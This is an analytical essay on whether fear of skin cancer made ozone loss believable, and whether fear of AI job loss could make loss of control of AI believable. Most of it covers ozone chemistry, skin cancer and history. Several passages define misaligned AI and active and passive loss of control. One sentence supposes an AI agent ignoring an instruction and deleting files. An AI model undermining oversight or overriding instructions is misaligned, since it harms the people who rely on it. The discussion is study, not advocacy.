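# Skin cancer and ozone loss, job loss and loss of control of AI: whether fear of a personal harm can make a catastrophe believable

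## The argument from ozone to AI

The argument from ozone to AI is about how people come to believe in a catastrophe they have not lived through. During the 1970s and 1980s, people feared skin cancer and learned that the ultraviolet sunlight that causes it would grow stronger if industrial chemicals destroyed the ozone layer. During the 2020s, many people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will take their jobs, and some researchers warn of a larger danger, that AI systems could escape human control. According to the argument, fear of skin cancer made ozone loss believable, but fear of unemployment cannot do the same for loss of control, because AI would not take jobs in the same way that it would escape control.

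Skin cancer and job loss are felt harms, meaning harms that people expect to suffer themselves. The collapse of the ozone layer and loss of control of AI are catastrophic harms, which fall on a whole society or on humanity. Campaigners need to understand how the two kinds connect because they must decide which to talk about.

### Two pairs of harms

Ozone is a form of oxygen. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the band of ultraviolet light that damages skin and other living tissue. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that strong ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart and that the chlorine they release destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring, forming what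 became known as the ozone hole. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible. According to *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the treaty's 198 parties have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. UNEP expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is uneven. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, measured the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring and attributed its size to an unusually powerful ring of polar winds.

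The Montreal Protocol averted the collapse of the ozone layer. UNEP cites a modelling study in which, without the treaty, UV-B could have increased about fivefold over this century, stunting plants everywhere. It also cites an American government estimate that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone, among people born between 1890 and 2100.

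Job displacement is the loss of paid work to AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with over 100 expert contributors, gives an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. The estimate includes jobs where AI would help workers as well as jobs where it would replace them, so it is not a forecast of layoffs. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, for instance because training rewarded something that only resembled the real goal. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use their capabilities that way, and people must deploy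 them where they have the opportunity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places loss of control among the risks whose consequences could be catastrophic or existential and hard to reverse, though nobody has observed it on that scale.

### The argument and its gap

The ozone half of the argument is familiar from writing about climate change, where authors often wonder why the public took ozone loss to heart but not climate change. The historian Juliana Adelman, in The Irish Times' *Ozone layer success story can be used to combat climate change*, remembers putting on sunscreen as a child and picturing Australians with no ozone to protect them. She credits the success of the ozone campaign partly to the link with sunburn and skin cancer, "tangible effects on people's individual bodies". In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar had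 already argued that ozone loss had two advantages that climate change lacked. It became a "hot crisis", a concrete and immediate risk with everyday relevance, and it came with easy metaphors from popular culture.

The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion when it is extended to AI. Here, a "mechanism" is the series of steps by which a cause produces a harm.

1. Skin cancer and ozone collapse share one mechanism, UV-B striking living tissue.
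2. Fear of skin cancer made ozone collapse more believable.
3. It did so because the two harms share a mechanism.
4. Job loss and loss of control have different mechanisms.
5. Therefore fear of job loss cannot make loss of control believable.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true. Premise 3 explains only why belief in the danger of skin cancer led to belief in the danger of ozone loss. It leaves open whether something else could link belief in two other dangers. If a man's kitchen floor is wet because his washing machine leaked, it does not follow that his neighbour, who has no washing machine, has a dry floor, because a pipe may have burst. Concluding "not T" from "if S, then T" and "not S" is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent.

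The argument becomes valid if a stronger claim takes the place of premise 3:

3*. Fear of a felt harm makes a catastrophic harm more believable *only if* the two harms share a mechanism.

A defender might reply that the word "because" already implies this, since if belief spread because the harms share a mechanism, it would not have spread otherwise. Even if that is true of ozone, it is a claim about skin cancer and the ozone layer, given the pictures, newspapers and politics of the time. It has no bearing on whether fear of job loss could make people believe in loss of control in some other way.

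In *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue*, Pongiglione (2012) makes a claim that resembles 3* but concerns the causal steps within a single danger. Pongiglione argues that people responded to ozone loss because they understood how their purchases damaged the layer and how the damage could harm them. Such understanding, on this view, is necessary for action but never enough by itself. A person could meet this requirement for AI by understanding separately how machines might take jobs and how they might escape control.

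A weaker conclusion still holds. Suppose fear of one harm is more likely to make another more believable when the two share a mechanism than it is across all pairs of harms. Then it must be less likely to do so when they have different mechanisms, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the two cases. Learning that job loss and loss of control have different mechanisms should therefore lower our expectation that fear of job loss will make loss of control more believable.

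How far it should fall depends on p(T | not S), the probability that fear of the personal harm makes the catastrophe more believable when the two do not share a mechanism. The ozone case gives no information about that number, because its harms did share one. In an invented example, half of all pairs share a mechanism, and fear increases belief in 60 per cent of those. If it also does so in 40 per cent of the other pairs, learning that the AI harms do not share a mechanism lowers the expectation from 50 per cent to 40, a small change. If it does so in only 5 per cent of them, the expectation drops from 32.5 per cent to 5, and the conclusion is nearly right despite the bad reasoning behind it.

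### Four relations between two harms

Two harms can be related in several ways, one of which is causal continuity, where the same mechanism produces both harms at different scales. For example, sliding snow can knock down a walker when it falls from a roof or bury a village when it falls from a mountain. The smaller slide doesn't cause the larger one, but a person who has been hit by it has some idea of what the larger one would be like. Skin cancer and ozone collapse are related in this way, but a thinner ozone layer would also cause more skin cancer, so skin cancer is one of the harms of the catastrophe as well as a small-scale likeness of it.

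A common cause is one factor that leads to two harms by separate mechanisms. A hard frost, for example, can kill a car battery and burst a water pipe. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach formalized the idea, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020). Two events A and B are positively correlated when p(A and B) > p(A)p(B). Under his principle, if neither causes the other, they have a common cause C, and the correlation disappears given C, so that p(A and B | C) = p(A | C)p(B | C). A driver who finds the battery dead has a reason to check the pipes, but learns nothing more about them from the battery if she has already read the thermometer.

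Greater autonomy in AI agents could bring both job loss and loss of control nearer, though by different steps. Bengio and colleagues write that agents able to manage longer, more complex tasks with greater autonomy would probably speed up labour market disruption. For loss of control, AI would probably need to operate autonomously for sustained periods, among other things.

In a causal chain, the first harm helps to bring about the second. For example, a woman breaks her glasses and, driving home without them, hits a gatepost. Job loss could lead to loss of control of AI in the same way. A company that dismisses its bookkeepers may give their passwords and payment authority to software, and Bengio and colleagues list access and permissions among the features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine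 oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any such effort. Replacing workers with AI comes close to being the mechanism of passive loss of control. Premise 4, that job loss and loss of control come about differently, is therefore much easier to defend for the active form.

A mere association exists only in people's minds. For example, a traveller who gets food poisoning in a port comes to distrust the ferries there. Job loss and loss of control share at least the word "AI", and a person who dislikes AI for one reason may more readily believe other bad things about it. Psychologists call the good or bad feeling that something evokes "affect", and it can sway people's judgments of risk even when they have no view about causes.

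### The relation people perceive

People can be wrong about causal continuity, common causes and causal chains, and their beliefs depend on the relation they think exists. For example, Skeptical Science, a website about climate myths, reported a survey in which 73 per cent of Americans wrongly thought that the ozone hole contributes at least a little to climate change. The Open University describes people picking the ozone hole, and even nuclear power plants, from a list of possible causes of climate change, although media coverage had made no such claim.

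Ozone loss and warming are related, but largely through a common cause. UNEP notes that most of the substances that destroy ozone are also potent greenhouse gases. In a popular account, the hole instead heats the planet by letting in more sunlight. The surveys show that people perceive a link, but not that the link made anyone readier to believe in climate change. A version of premise 2 about ozone and warming would need evidence of that effect.

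This difference between real and perceived relations opens a second gap in the argument. Premise 3 is plausible only as a claim about perception, since a shared mechanism that nobody knew of could not have persuaded anybody. Premise 4, as it stands, is about how AI works, but to connect with premise 3 it would have to be about how people *think* AI works. Perhaps many people imagine a single process in which machines grow steadily more capable, take over the work and then take over everything else. In that case they see one mechanism where engineers see two, and even 3*, if it is also read as a claim about perception, allows fear of job loss to make loss of control believable. It is equally possible for two harms to have a real common cause that almost nobody has noticed, in which case fear of one will not make the other more believable.

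### Fear of a harm and evidence of it

The phrase "job fear" can refer both to fear of losing a job and to evidence that AI is displacing workers, which can affect belief differently. An accountant may fear losing their job to AI even if nobody at their firm has lost one. In a town where an employer has replaced its translators with software, residents have evidence of displacement whether or not they are afraid. Credibility transfer is a rise in belief in one danger that results from fear or evidence of another, and it is worth asking which of the two causes the rise.

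Evidence E supports a claim H when E is more likely if H is true than if H is false, so that p(E | H) / p(E | not H) is greater than 1. Job losses to AI show that AI systems can do skilled work with little supervision, which is evidence of capability, the first of the three conditions for loss of control. They are hardly relevant to propensity, because employers would replace workers with obedient systems just as readily as with misaligned ones, and probably more readily. The ratio is therefore close to 1 for the claim that AI systems are misaligned.

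The same test complicates the ozone story. The warning about ozone joined three claims: CFCs destroy ozone, a thinner layer lets more UV-B through, and more UV-B means more skin cancer. A bad sunburn or a relative's melanoma is evidence only for the third, since people burned in the sun long before anyone made CFCs. The evidence that CFCs destroy ozone came from Molina and Rowland's chemistry and from measurements over Antarctica. Fear of skin cancer could make people believe that losing the ozone layer would hurt them, but it gave them no reason to think the layer was being lost. So premise 2, if true, may be true only of the belief about consequences. With AI, that may well not be the belief people doubt, because a person can readily accept that uncontrollable machines would be dreadful and still doubt that anyone will ever build them.

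Fear may also change people's beliefs without evidence, and it can weaken a belief as well as strengthen it. Pongiglione cites field studies in regions that warming had already affected. People there felt the risk was so large that nothing they did could matter, and they fell into a kind of psychological denial.

### Belief, worry, priority and action

Making a danger believable is a modest achievement, and people who discuss the ozone case often move from it to larger ones, such as getting people to worry about the danger, give it priority or act on it. Believing in a danger means thinking it is real. Worrying about it means being troubled by it, and giving it priority means ranking it above other problems. Acting on it means doing something, such as boycotting a product or voting for a ban.

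These outcomes can differ widely. In European surveys from 2009, which Pongiglione summarises, only 10 per cent of respondents thought climate change was not a serious problem, and Europeans ranked it second among the world's problems. Yet 4 per cent named the environment as a main concern for their own country, and 5 per cent as a problem in their own lives. Although 63 per cent said they had already taken action against climate change, just 15 per cent had cut down on driving. In a 2008 survey, 34 per cent of the people who had done nothing said they would like to act but did not know what to do, so they did not lack belief or worry.

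*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar spread for AI. In various polls, around 60 per cent of people said that loss-of-control scenarios concerned them, while other research found that the public considers an AI catastrophe unlikely. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different questions and samples, but it suggests that many people worry about something they do not much expect. Three years of prominent warnings had not led to mass mobilisation, and in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

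Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start from jobs and other near harms. They want AI to become a higher political priority, until voters demand regulation. This could work even if the public never comes to believe in loss of control, so their advice does not contradict the argument from ozone to AI, and conclusion 5 could still be true.

### Evidence for and against each premise

Premise 1 depends on the physics of sunlight and the biology of skin. Premise 2 is historical and depends largely on the order of events. Adelman first remembered the Montreal Protocol as the moment when people became aware of the problem, then corrected the memory. American consumers had known about the hazards of CFCs for over a decade by the time the treaty took effect, and had already cut back. For Premise 2 to hold, people must have feared skin cancer early enough for that fear to contribute to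 the cutback. The influence may also have run the other way, with people coming to fear the sun because of news about ozone.

Premise 3 is harder to test because ozone differs from AI in several respects. The Irish Times column mentions simple pictures of the hole, the small number of rich countries that made CFCs, and American leadership. Pongiglione adds that boycotting CFC products required no real change of habits. One case cannot show which of these mattered. Ozone can be compared, to some extent, with other dangers that joined a bodily fear to a larger threat, such as nuclear fallout and air pollution. Psychological experiments can also vary the link between two dangers while keeping the rest fixed. A single solid case in which credibility transferred between harms that people knew to have different mechanisms would refute 3*.

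Research on automation and on misaligned systems bears on premise 4, but that premise concerns only jobs. An AI agent that ignores an instruction and deletes someone's files would do a small, personal harm through a mechanism much closer to that of loss of control. So even a reader who fully accepts 3* has no grounds for ruling out that some felt harm could make loss of control believable.

Conclusion 5 can be tested directly. Surveys can measure whether people who fear for their jobs also fear loss of control, but a correlation may have a common cause, such as general distrust of technology companies. Experiments that assign messages at random avoid this problem, but they need to measure belief as well as worry. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich ran an experiment in the opposite direction, testing whether warnings of a distant catastrophe make people less alert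 to present harms from AI. The warnings raised fear of catastrophe, but respondents remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, and they could tell the two kinds of danger apart. A test of conclusion 5 would first show people messages about job losses, then measure their belief in loss of control.

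## How ultraviolet radiation links skin cancer to ozone loss

Premise 1 is that skin cancer and the collapse of the ozone layer share one mechanism, UV-B striking living tissue. This is mostly right as physics, since the UV-B that can give a sunbather a tumour would, in much larger doses, stunt crops and kill plankton. But the two harms differ in what has to happen before and after the UV-B reaches living tissue.

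### From a spray can to a tumour

CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they survive for decades and air currents carry them up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen behind. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which forms more ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine unchanged. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. As a result, a modest quantity of refrigerant and spray-can gas could thin the ozone layer around the planet.

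Much more ozone is destroyed over Antarctica. NOAA explains that in winter, a ring of polar winds traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles free chlorine from its stable compounds, and when the sun returns in spring, the chlorine quickly destroys ozone. On 17 October 2026, ozone above the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units, its lowest value of the year. That much pure ozone would form a layer about 1 millimetre thick at ordinary surface temperature and pressure. A typical amount over the rest of the world is about 300 units, or 3 millimetres.

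Ozone absorbs UV-B (wavelengths of 280 to 320 nanometres) far better than UV-A (320 to 400 nanometres). A thinner ozone layer therefore lets more UV-B reach the ground but leaves the amount of UV-A almost unchanged.

In skin, DNA absorbs UV-B directly. The energy can fuse two neighbouring letters of the genetic code into a cyclobutane pyrimidine dimer. Cells repair most dimers, but a cell that divides before the repair may copy the wrong letter, and enough wrong letters in the genes that control growth can start a tumour. UV also suppresses immune cells in the skin that would otherwise destroy abnormal cells, according to *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* (Neale, Lucas and colleagues, 2023), a review for the UN panel on the environmental effects of ozone loss. In mice, blocking parts of this suppression prevented UV from causing cancer, which suggests that mutations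 often lead to cancer only when the immune system is also weakened.

### How much cancer a thinner layer causes

Two ratios connect ozone to cancer. One is the rise in UV for each 1 per cent of ozone lost, and the other is the rise in cancer for each 1 per cent of extra UV, which modellers call the biological amplification factor (BAF). EPA's *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020), in which the US Environmental Protection Agency describes how it forecasts UV-related illness, gives the standard formula:

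incidence with ozone loss ÷ incidence without it = 1 + BAF × (relative rise in cumulative UV exposure)

*Environmental Air Pollutants Affecting Skin Functions with Systemic Implications*, a review of pollution and skin, gives a rule of thumb that combines the two ratios. Each 1 per cent of ozone lost raises UV-B by 2 per cent, squamous cell carcinoma by 3 to 4.6 per cent and melanoma by 1 to 2 per cent. Melanoma is the deadliest of the main skin cancers, while basal cell carcinoma is the most common and rarely spreads. A figure for basal cell carcinoma can be calculated from the amplification factors, which EPA takes from work that de Gruijl and Forbes published in 1995. De Gruijl's estimates were about 2.5 for squamous and 1.4 for basal cell carcinoma. If squamous cancers rise by 3 to 4.6 per cent, cancer-causing UV must have risen by 1.2 to 1.8 per cent, so basal cell cancers should rise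 by about 1.7 to 2.6 per cent.

According to NOAA, average ozone between 60° south and 60° north in the mid-2010s was roughly 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 level. The table applies the rule to a lasting loss of that size in an invented region with 1,500 skin cancers a year.

| Cancer | Rise per 1% of ozone lost | Rise after a 2% loss | Cases a year before | Extra cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
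| Basal cell carcinoma | 1.7–2.6% | 3.4–5.2% | 1,000 | 34–52 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 3–4.6% | 6–9.2% | 400 | 24–37 |
| Melanoma | 1–2% | 2–4% | 100 | 2–4 |

The region would have 60 to 93 more cases a year, a rise of 4 to 6 per cent. The full increase would not appear at once, because the formula uses lifetime exposure. A woman who was 40 when the ozone layer thinned and develops skin cancer at 80 would have spent half her life under the stronger ultraviolet radiation. If every year counts equally, as EPA assumes, her extra risk is half of what the table implies.

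The percentages are also less certain than they look. Moan and Dahlback (1992), in *The relationship between skin cancers, solar radiation and ozone depletion*, estimated that a 10 per cent loss of ozone would raise squamous cell carcinoma by 16 to 18 per cent, about half the review's figure. For melanoma they estimated a rise of 19 per cent for men, near the top of the 10 to 20 per cent that the review's rule implies, and 32 per cent for women, well above it. They used cancer rates in Norway, which rise towards the south. Southerners may also sunbathe more, which would lead the estimates to overstate the effect of the light itself. All the estimates show skin cancer rising as ozone falls, and none makes a 2 per cent loss of ozone a large cause of cancer.

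### Eyes, crops and plankton

UV-B also harms the eyes. It contributes to cataract, a clouding of the lens, and EPA expects the Montreal Protocol to prevent 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That is an upper bound because it counts three forms of cataract, only one of which is clearly linked to UV. UV can also weaken defences against infection and reactivate dormant viruses, but Neale and colleagues report that the same suppression of the immune system may benefit people with multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the body.

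According to the UN panel's review of land ecosystems, *Interactive effects of changes in UV radiation and climate on terrestrial ecosystems*, most plant species have evolved ways to withstand or avoid UV at the levels found under a healthy ozone layer, and moderate UV can even help crops resist pests. The panel expects serious damage only above those levels. Without the treaty, UV would probably have exceeded them and greatly reduced both plant growth and the variety of species.

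At sea, UV damages the DNA of copepods, tiny crustaceans that eat plant plankton and are eaten by larger animals. The damage begins much as it does in human skin, but the dose also depends on factors other than ozone. *Copepod Mortality due to Short‐Term Exposure to Natural Ultraviolet Radiation* lists ice cover, water clarity and the mixing that carries animals up and down. Copepods in polar and subpolar waters also have several defences of their own, while a bather on a beach has less shielding from the sun.

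### The world avoided

Nobody has observed UV at the levels that would cause ecological collapse. Scientists study those levels with "world avoided" models, which simulate the atmosphere as if governments had never limited CFCs. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes several, including one from 2009 by the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues. They let chlorine grow by 3 per cent a year until 2065. In their simulation, the planet had 17 per cent less ozone in 2020 than in 1980, and 67 per cent less by 2065. By 2060, the UV that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

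Ozone loss in this model was sometimes too abrupt to predict by extrapolating from the slow losses of earlier decades. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the kind of reactions that now destroy ozone over Antarctica.

Paul Young and colleagues, in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), modelled how ozone loss without the treaty would affect the climate. In their simulations, plants under stronger UV grew less and took up less carbon dioxide. By the last two decades of this century, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon than they would under the treaty. The carbon left in the air warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1 °C, on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves. This result is less certain than the ozone figures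 because it extrapolates from experiments on UV and plant growth, most of which used far lower doses.

EPA's forecast of 443 million avoided skin cancers, which UNEP cites, also compares the world under the treaty with one without controls. About 432 million of these are basal or squamous cell carcinomas, which seldom kill. The total includes cancers that people born by 2100 would develop during the following century. If the count stops in 2100, the total falls to 104 million. EPA warns that such totals are extremely sensitive to assumptions about the future.

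The predicted number of cancers also depends on the formula that relates them to UV dose. If UV rose fivefold and the amplification factor were 2.5, EPA's standard formula would give 1 + 2.5 × 4, or 11 times as many cancers. EPA's model also offers a power formula, which would give 5^2.5, or about 56 times as many. The two formulas almost coincide for a rise in UV of a few per cent, so evidence from small changes cannot show which is right for large ones.

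All these models make the unlikely assumption that industry keeps expanding its use of CFCs for decades while the damage mounts and nobody intervenes. Without the Montreal Protocol, there would probably still have been some weaker restriction later, so the models are best read as estimates of what CFCs could do.

Neale and colleagues estimate that the treaty prevented a rise in UV of up to 20 per cent between 1996 and 2020 in the latitudes where most people live. Bernhard, Bais and colleagues (2023), in *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, found that the changes in UV measured from 1996 to 2018 were small or statistically insignificant, as models that include the treaty predict.

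The next full UN assessment of the ozone layer is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 edition, as NOAA summarises it, found continuing recovery over Antarctica but only limited, low-confidence evidence of recovery elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that much more escapes. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) reports that these leaks could delay recovery by seven years, from 2066 to 2073.

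### Ordinary sunlight and a distant hole

The skin cancers of the 1970s and 1980s had almost nothing to do with CFCs. Moan and Dahlback found that melanoma rates in Norway rose by 350 per cent among men and 440 per cent among women between 1957 and 1984. Over the same years the yearly dose of cancer-causing sunlight, which they calculated from ozone measurements, showed no upward trend. They estimated that even a 10 per cent loss of ozone would have raised melanoma rates by only 19 to 32 per cent. Changes in how people lived explain the rise better. Neale and colleagues mention sunbeds and holidays in sunny countries, and warn that better screening and diagnosis have also inflated the trends.

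UV damage accumulates over a lifetime, so cancers from ozone loss appear decades after the loss. The EPA dates the thinning from about 1980 and expects the resulting melanomas in the United States to peak in 2036 at roughly 1,000 a year, equal to about 1.5 per cent of the melanomas Americans were getting each year around 2010. When Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, the tumours people had seen in their relatives came from ordinary sunlight through a nearly intact ozone layer. The US government's skin cancer projections of the 1980s also mainly concerned people who had not yet fallen ill.

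Geography also weakens the link. The deepest losses occurred over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives, while the ozone above most of the world's population thinned by a few per cent. The chemistry differs too. EPA treats mid-latitude ozone as falling in a straight line as chlorine rises, but Antarctic ozone responds non-linearly once chlorine passes a threshold. So although the Antarctic hole proved that chlorine could destroy ozone on a vast scale, a person in Sydney or Chicago could not work out their own risk from its size.

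Melanoma is the skin cancer that people had most reason to fear, but its connection to ozone is the least certain. *Associations between environmental factors and incidence of cutaneous melanoma. Review* cites research that attributes 92 per cent of melanomas to UV-A, which ozone hardly filters. It also notes that rates of non-melanoma skin cancer differ far more between Australia and Norway than melanoma rates do, as expected if melanoma depended less on UV-B, the band that varies strongly with latitude. The comparison is suggestive, but Norwegians getting sunburnt in Spain would also weaken the link between melanoma and latitude.

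The genetic evidence suggests a larger role for UV-B than the estimate of 92 per cent for UV-A allows. Neale and colleagues describe the mutations that UV typically causes in melanomas, and only some of them resemble the indirect damage that the UV-A account depends on. They attribute 75 per cent of melanomas worldwide to excess UV but do not separate the effects of UV-A and UV-B. EPA's forecasts do not settle the question either, because they weight each wavelength by how much squamous cell carcinoma it causes in hairless mice, adjusted for human skin, and apply the same weights to melanoma.

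The personal risk also varied from person to person. People with deeply pigmented skin have a very low risk of skin cancer from UV, and the EPA calculates skin cancers only for light-skinned groups. A failure of crops or fisheries would have threatened everybody, including many people who had little reason to fear skin cancer.

Ecological collapse also requires steps that skin cancer does not. A tumour requires a dose of UV, unrepaired damage and time. For a fishery to fail, enough UV must get through the water to kill more plankton than the survivors can replace, and the fish must have no other food. For damage to plants to warm the climate, UV must exceed what plants can tolerate across whole continents, and the carbon they no longer store must stay in the air. At each step, adaptation or species that tolerate UV better might reduce the harm. A person who knows that UV-B causes cancer can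 therefore infer that plankton are vulnerable, but very little about whether the oceans would collapse.

### What skin cancer and ozone collapse share

UV-B radiation links skin cancer to ozone collapse because it damages DNA in both human skin and copepods. A thinner ozone layer lets through more UV-B, which causes more of this damage. This part of premise 1 is secure, and readers can follow it without training in chemistry.

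Premise 1 is true only of the middle of the causal chain, where ultraviolet radiation reaches living cells. The link doesn't extend back to CFCs, because most skin cancers would have occurred without them. It also doesn't extend all the way to ecological collapse, because we can't infer the dose at which harvests fail from the number of tumours in a city. If fear of skin cancer did make ozone loss believable, then a shared mechanism can be persuasive even when it covers only part of the chain.

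## Whether fear of skin cancer made the ozone threat believable

Premise 2 is that fear of skin cancer made ozone collapse more believable, and premise 3 is that it did so because the two harms share a mechanism. Sheldon Ungar's account best supports both premises. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, Ungar begins with the paradox that the more specialists discover, the more there is for everyone else not to know. Most people stay ignorant of most science, so Ungar asks why so many learned something about ozone.

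Ungar gives two reasons why people found the ozone threat believable. The first is that they could already picture it. Writers routinely presented the ozone layer as a shield, and Vice points out that anyone who had watched Star Trek knew what happens to a spaceship when its shields go down. The second is that the danger felt close. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, an article about public opinion in Spain, connects the two, because people pictured sunlight coming through the hole and giving them skin cancer.

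The amount of news coverage doesn't explain why ozone caught on and climate change did not. According to Pongiglione, Ungar found that climate change received twice as many stories as ozone on the evening news of the three big American networks, and about as many in the New York Times.

Pongiglione describes a survey of 1,701 British pupils aged 11 to 16, published in 1994, in which 80 per cent knew that CFCs damage the ozone layer. About 70 per cent of the youngest and 90 per cent of the oldest knew that a thinner layer would mean stronger ultraviolet light and more skin cancer. Swedish students were unsure what ozone was, but they understood that a barrier had thinned and let more sunlight through. So people could understand the mechanism without knowing the chemistry, as premise 3 requires. But these pupils answered years after governments had signed the treaty, and the questions measured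 knowledge rather than fear.

Two scientists who worked on the ozone hole remember the cancer link as important. Susan Solomon, who led a 1986 expedition to Antarctica to study the hole's chemistry, told a symposium that people had understood that ozone loss would cause more skin cancer in their own lifetimes, as Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* reports. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), she argues that people solve environmental problems that feel personal, that they can perceive and that have practical solutions. On the personal part, she says, "if we're going to get skin cancer, that's a scary prospect". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the hole's discoverers, also mentions cancer in a 2010 essay quoted in Moseman's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action*. He lists it beside strong evidence, the threatening sound of the word "hole", and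 the fact that nobody was telling people to change their lives radically.

Both scientists were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and they studied the atmosphere, not public opinion. They were also explaining why the world had acted on ozone but not on climate change. That question draws attention to anything ozone had and climate change lacked, whether or not it affected the outcome.

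### Spray cans before the hole

Ungar's two advantages came about a decade apart. Campaigners were talking about skin cancer almost from the start, but nobody reported a hole until 1985. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) put the cancer link in its headline and included a Harvard forecast that the ozone layer would shrink by 10 per cent within 15 years. Solomon remembers the early forecast as a loss of a few per cent in a century. Americans in 1975 may have been reacting to a much nearer danger than she describes.

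Consumers reacted before federal agencies ordered the phase-out in March 1978. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that the amount of fluorocarbon gases released from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of roughly 40 per cent. Solomon credits consumers, who she says moved away from spray cans and destroyed the market for CFC propellants.

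The figures can't confirm that, because they measure propellant, not how many cans people bought. If a company replaced the CFCs in its hairspray with another gas, the total fell even if every customer kept buying it. The EPA said consumers might not notice any difference, since many producers had already switched. SC Johnson says it removed CFC propellants from its production lines in June 1975. Oregon became the first state to ban them that same month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In 1977, federal agencies also announced warning labels, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) said were meant to encourage consumers to cut back. Companies and governments therefore caused some of the fall, though they may have been responding to worried customers.

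The SC Johnson decision also shows that some of this action required little belief. The chief executive, Sam Johnson, said only that his scientists thought the ozone hypothesis "may be possible". The following month the CPSC rejected NRDC's petition, saying there was too little evidence that CFCs harmed the ozone layer. A shopper could likewise decide that even a small chance that spray cans caused cancer was reason enough to switch to roll-on deodorant, which cost little and worked well.

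The use of CFCs kept growing where switching was harder. *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), gives sales figures for CFC-12, one of the main CFCs.

| Use of CFC-12 | 1976 (thousand tonnes) | 1987 (thousand tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol propellant | 237 | 114 | −52% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 128 | 219 | +71% |
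| Foams | 15 | 68 | +356% |
| Other | 31 | 23 | −24% |
| Total | 411 | 425 | +3% |

By 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol, growing use of CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams had cancelled out the entire reduction from spray cans. Pongiglione sees later evidence of public understanding in a sharp drop in CFC consumption between 1986 and 1991, and in a 1987 boycott of foam packaging in Berkeley, California. The boycott is good evidence that some people understood the cause, but the drop is weaker evidence because the treaty restricted supply from 1989.

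Opinion polls would be a better test of premise 2 than sales, but Pongiglione notes that ozone, unlike climate change, has no dedicated international surveys of what the public understood. In May 1989, two years after the treaty, Gallup asked Americans which environmental problems they worried about a great deal. Polluted rivers and lakes worried 72 per cent, air pollution 63 per cent, damage to the ozone layer 51 per cent and global warming 35 per cent. Ozone loss worried more people than global warming did, which fits Ungar's contrast between the two, but even when it was famous it worried fewer people than water pollution did. Because the poll measured worry, and only after the treaty, it can't show whether fear of skin cancer had made anyone believe in ozone loss in the 1970s.

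It isn't clear that the fear came first, because in some places people may have learned to fear the sun from news about ozone. Australia's "Slip! Slop! Slap!" campaign, which taught people to cover up in the sun, began in 1980, after Americans had cut back on CFC propellants. Pongiglione credits such campaigns with spreading knowledge of the sun's dangers, including those due to ozone loss.

### Hats and sunglasses

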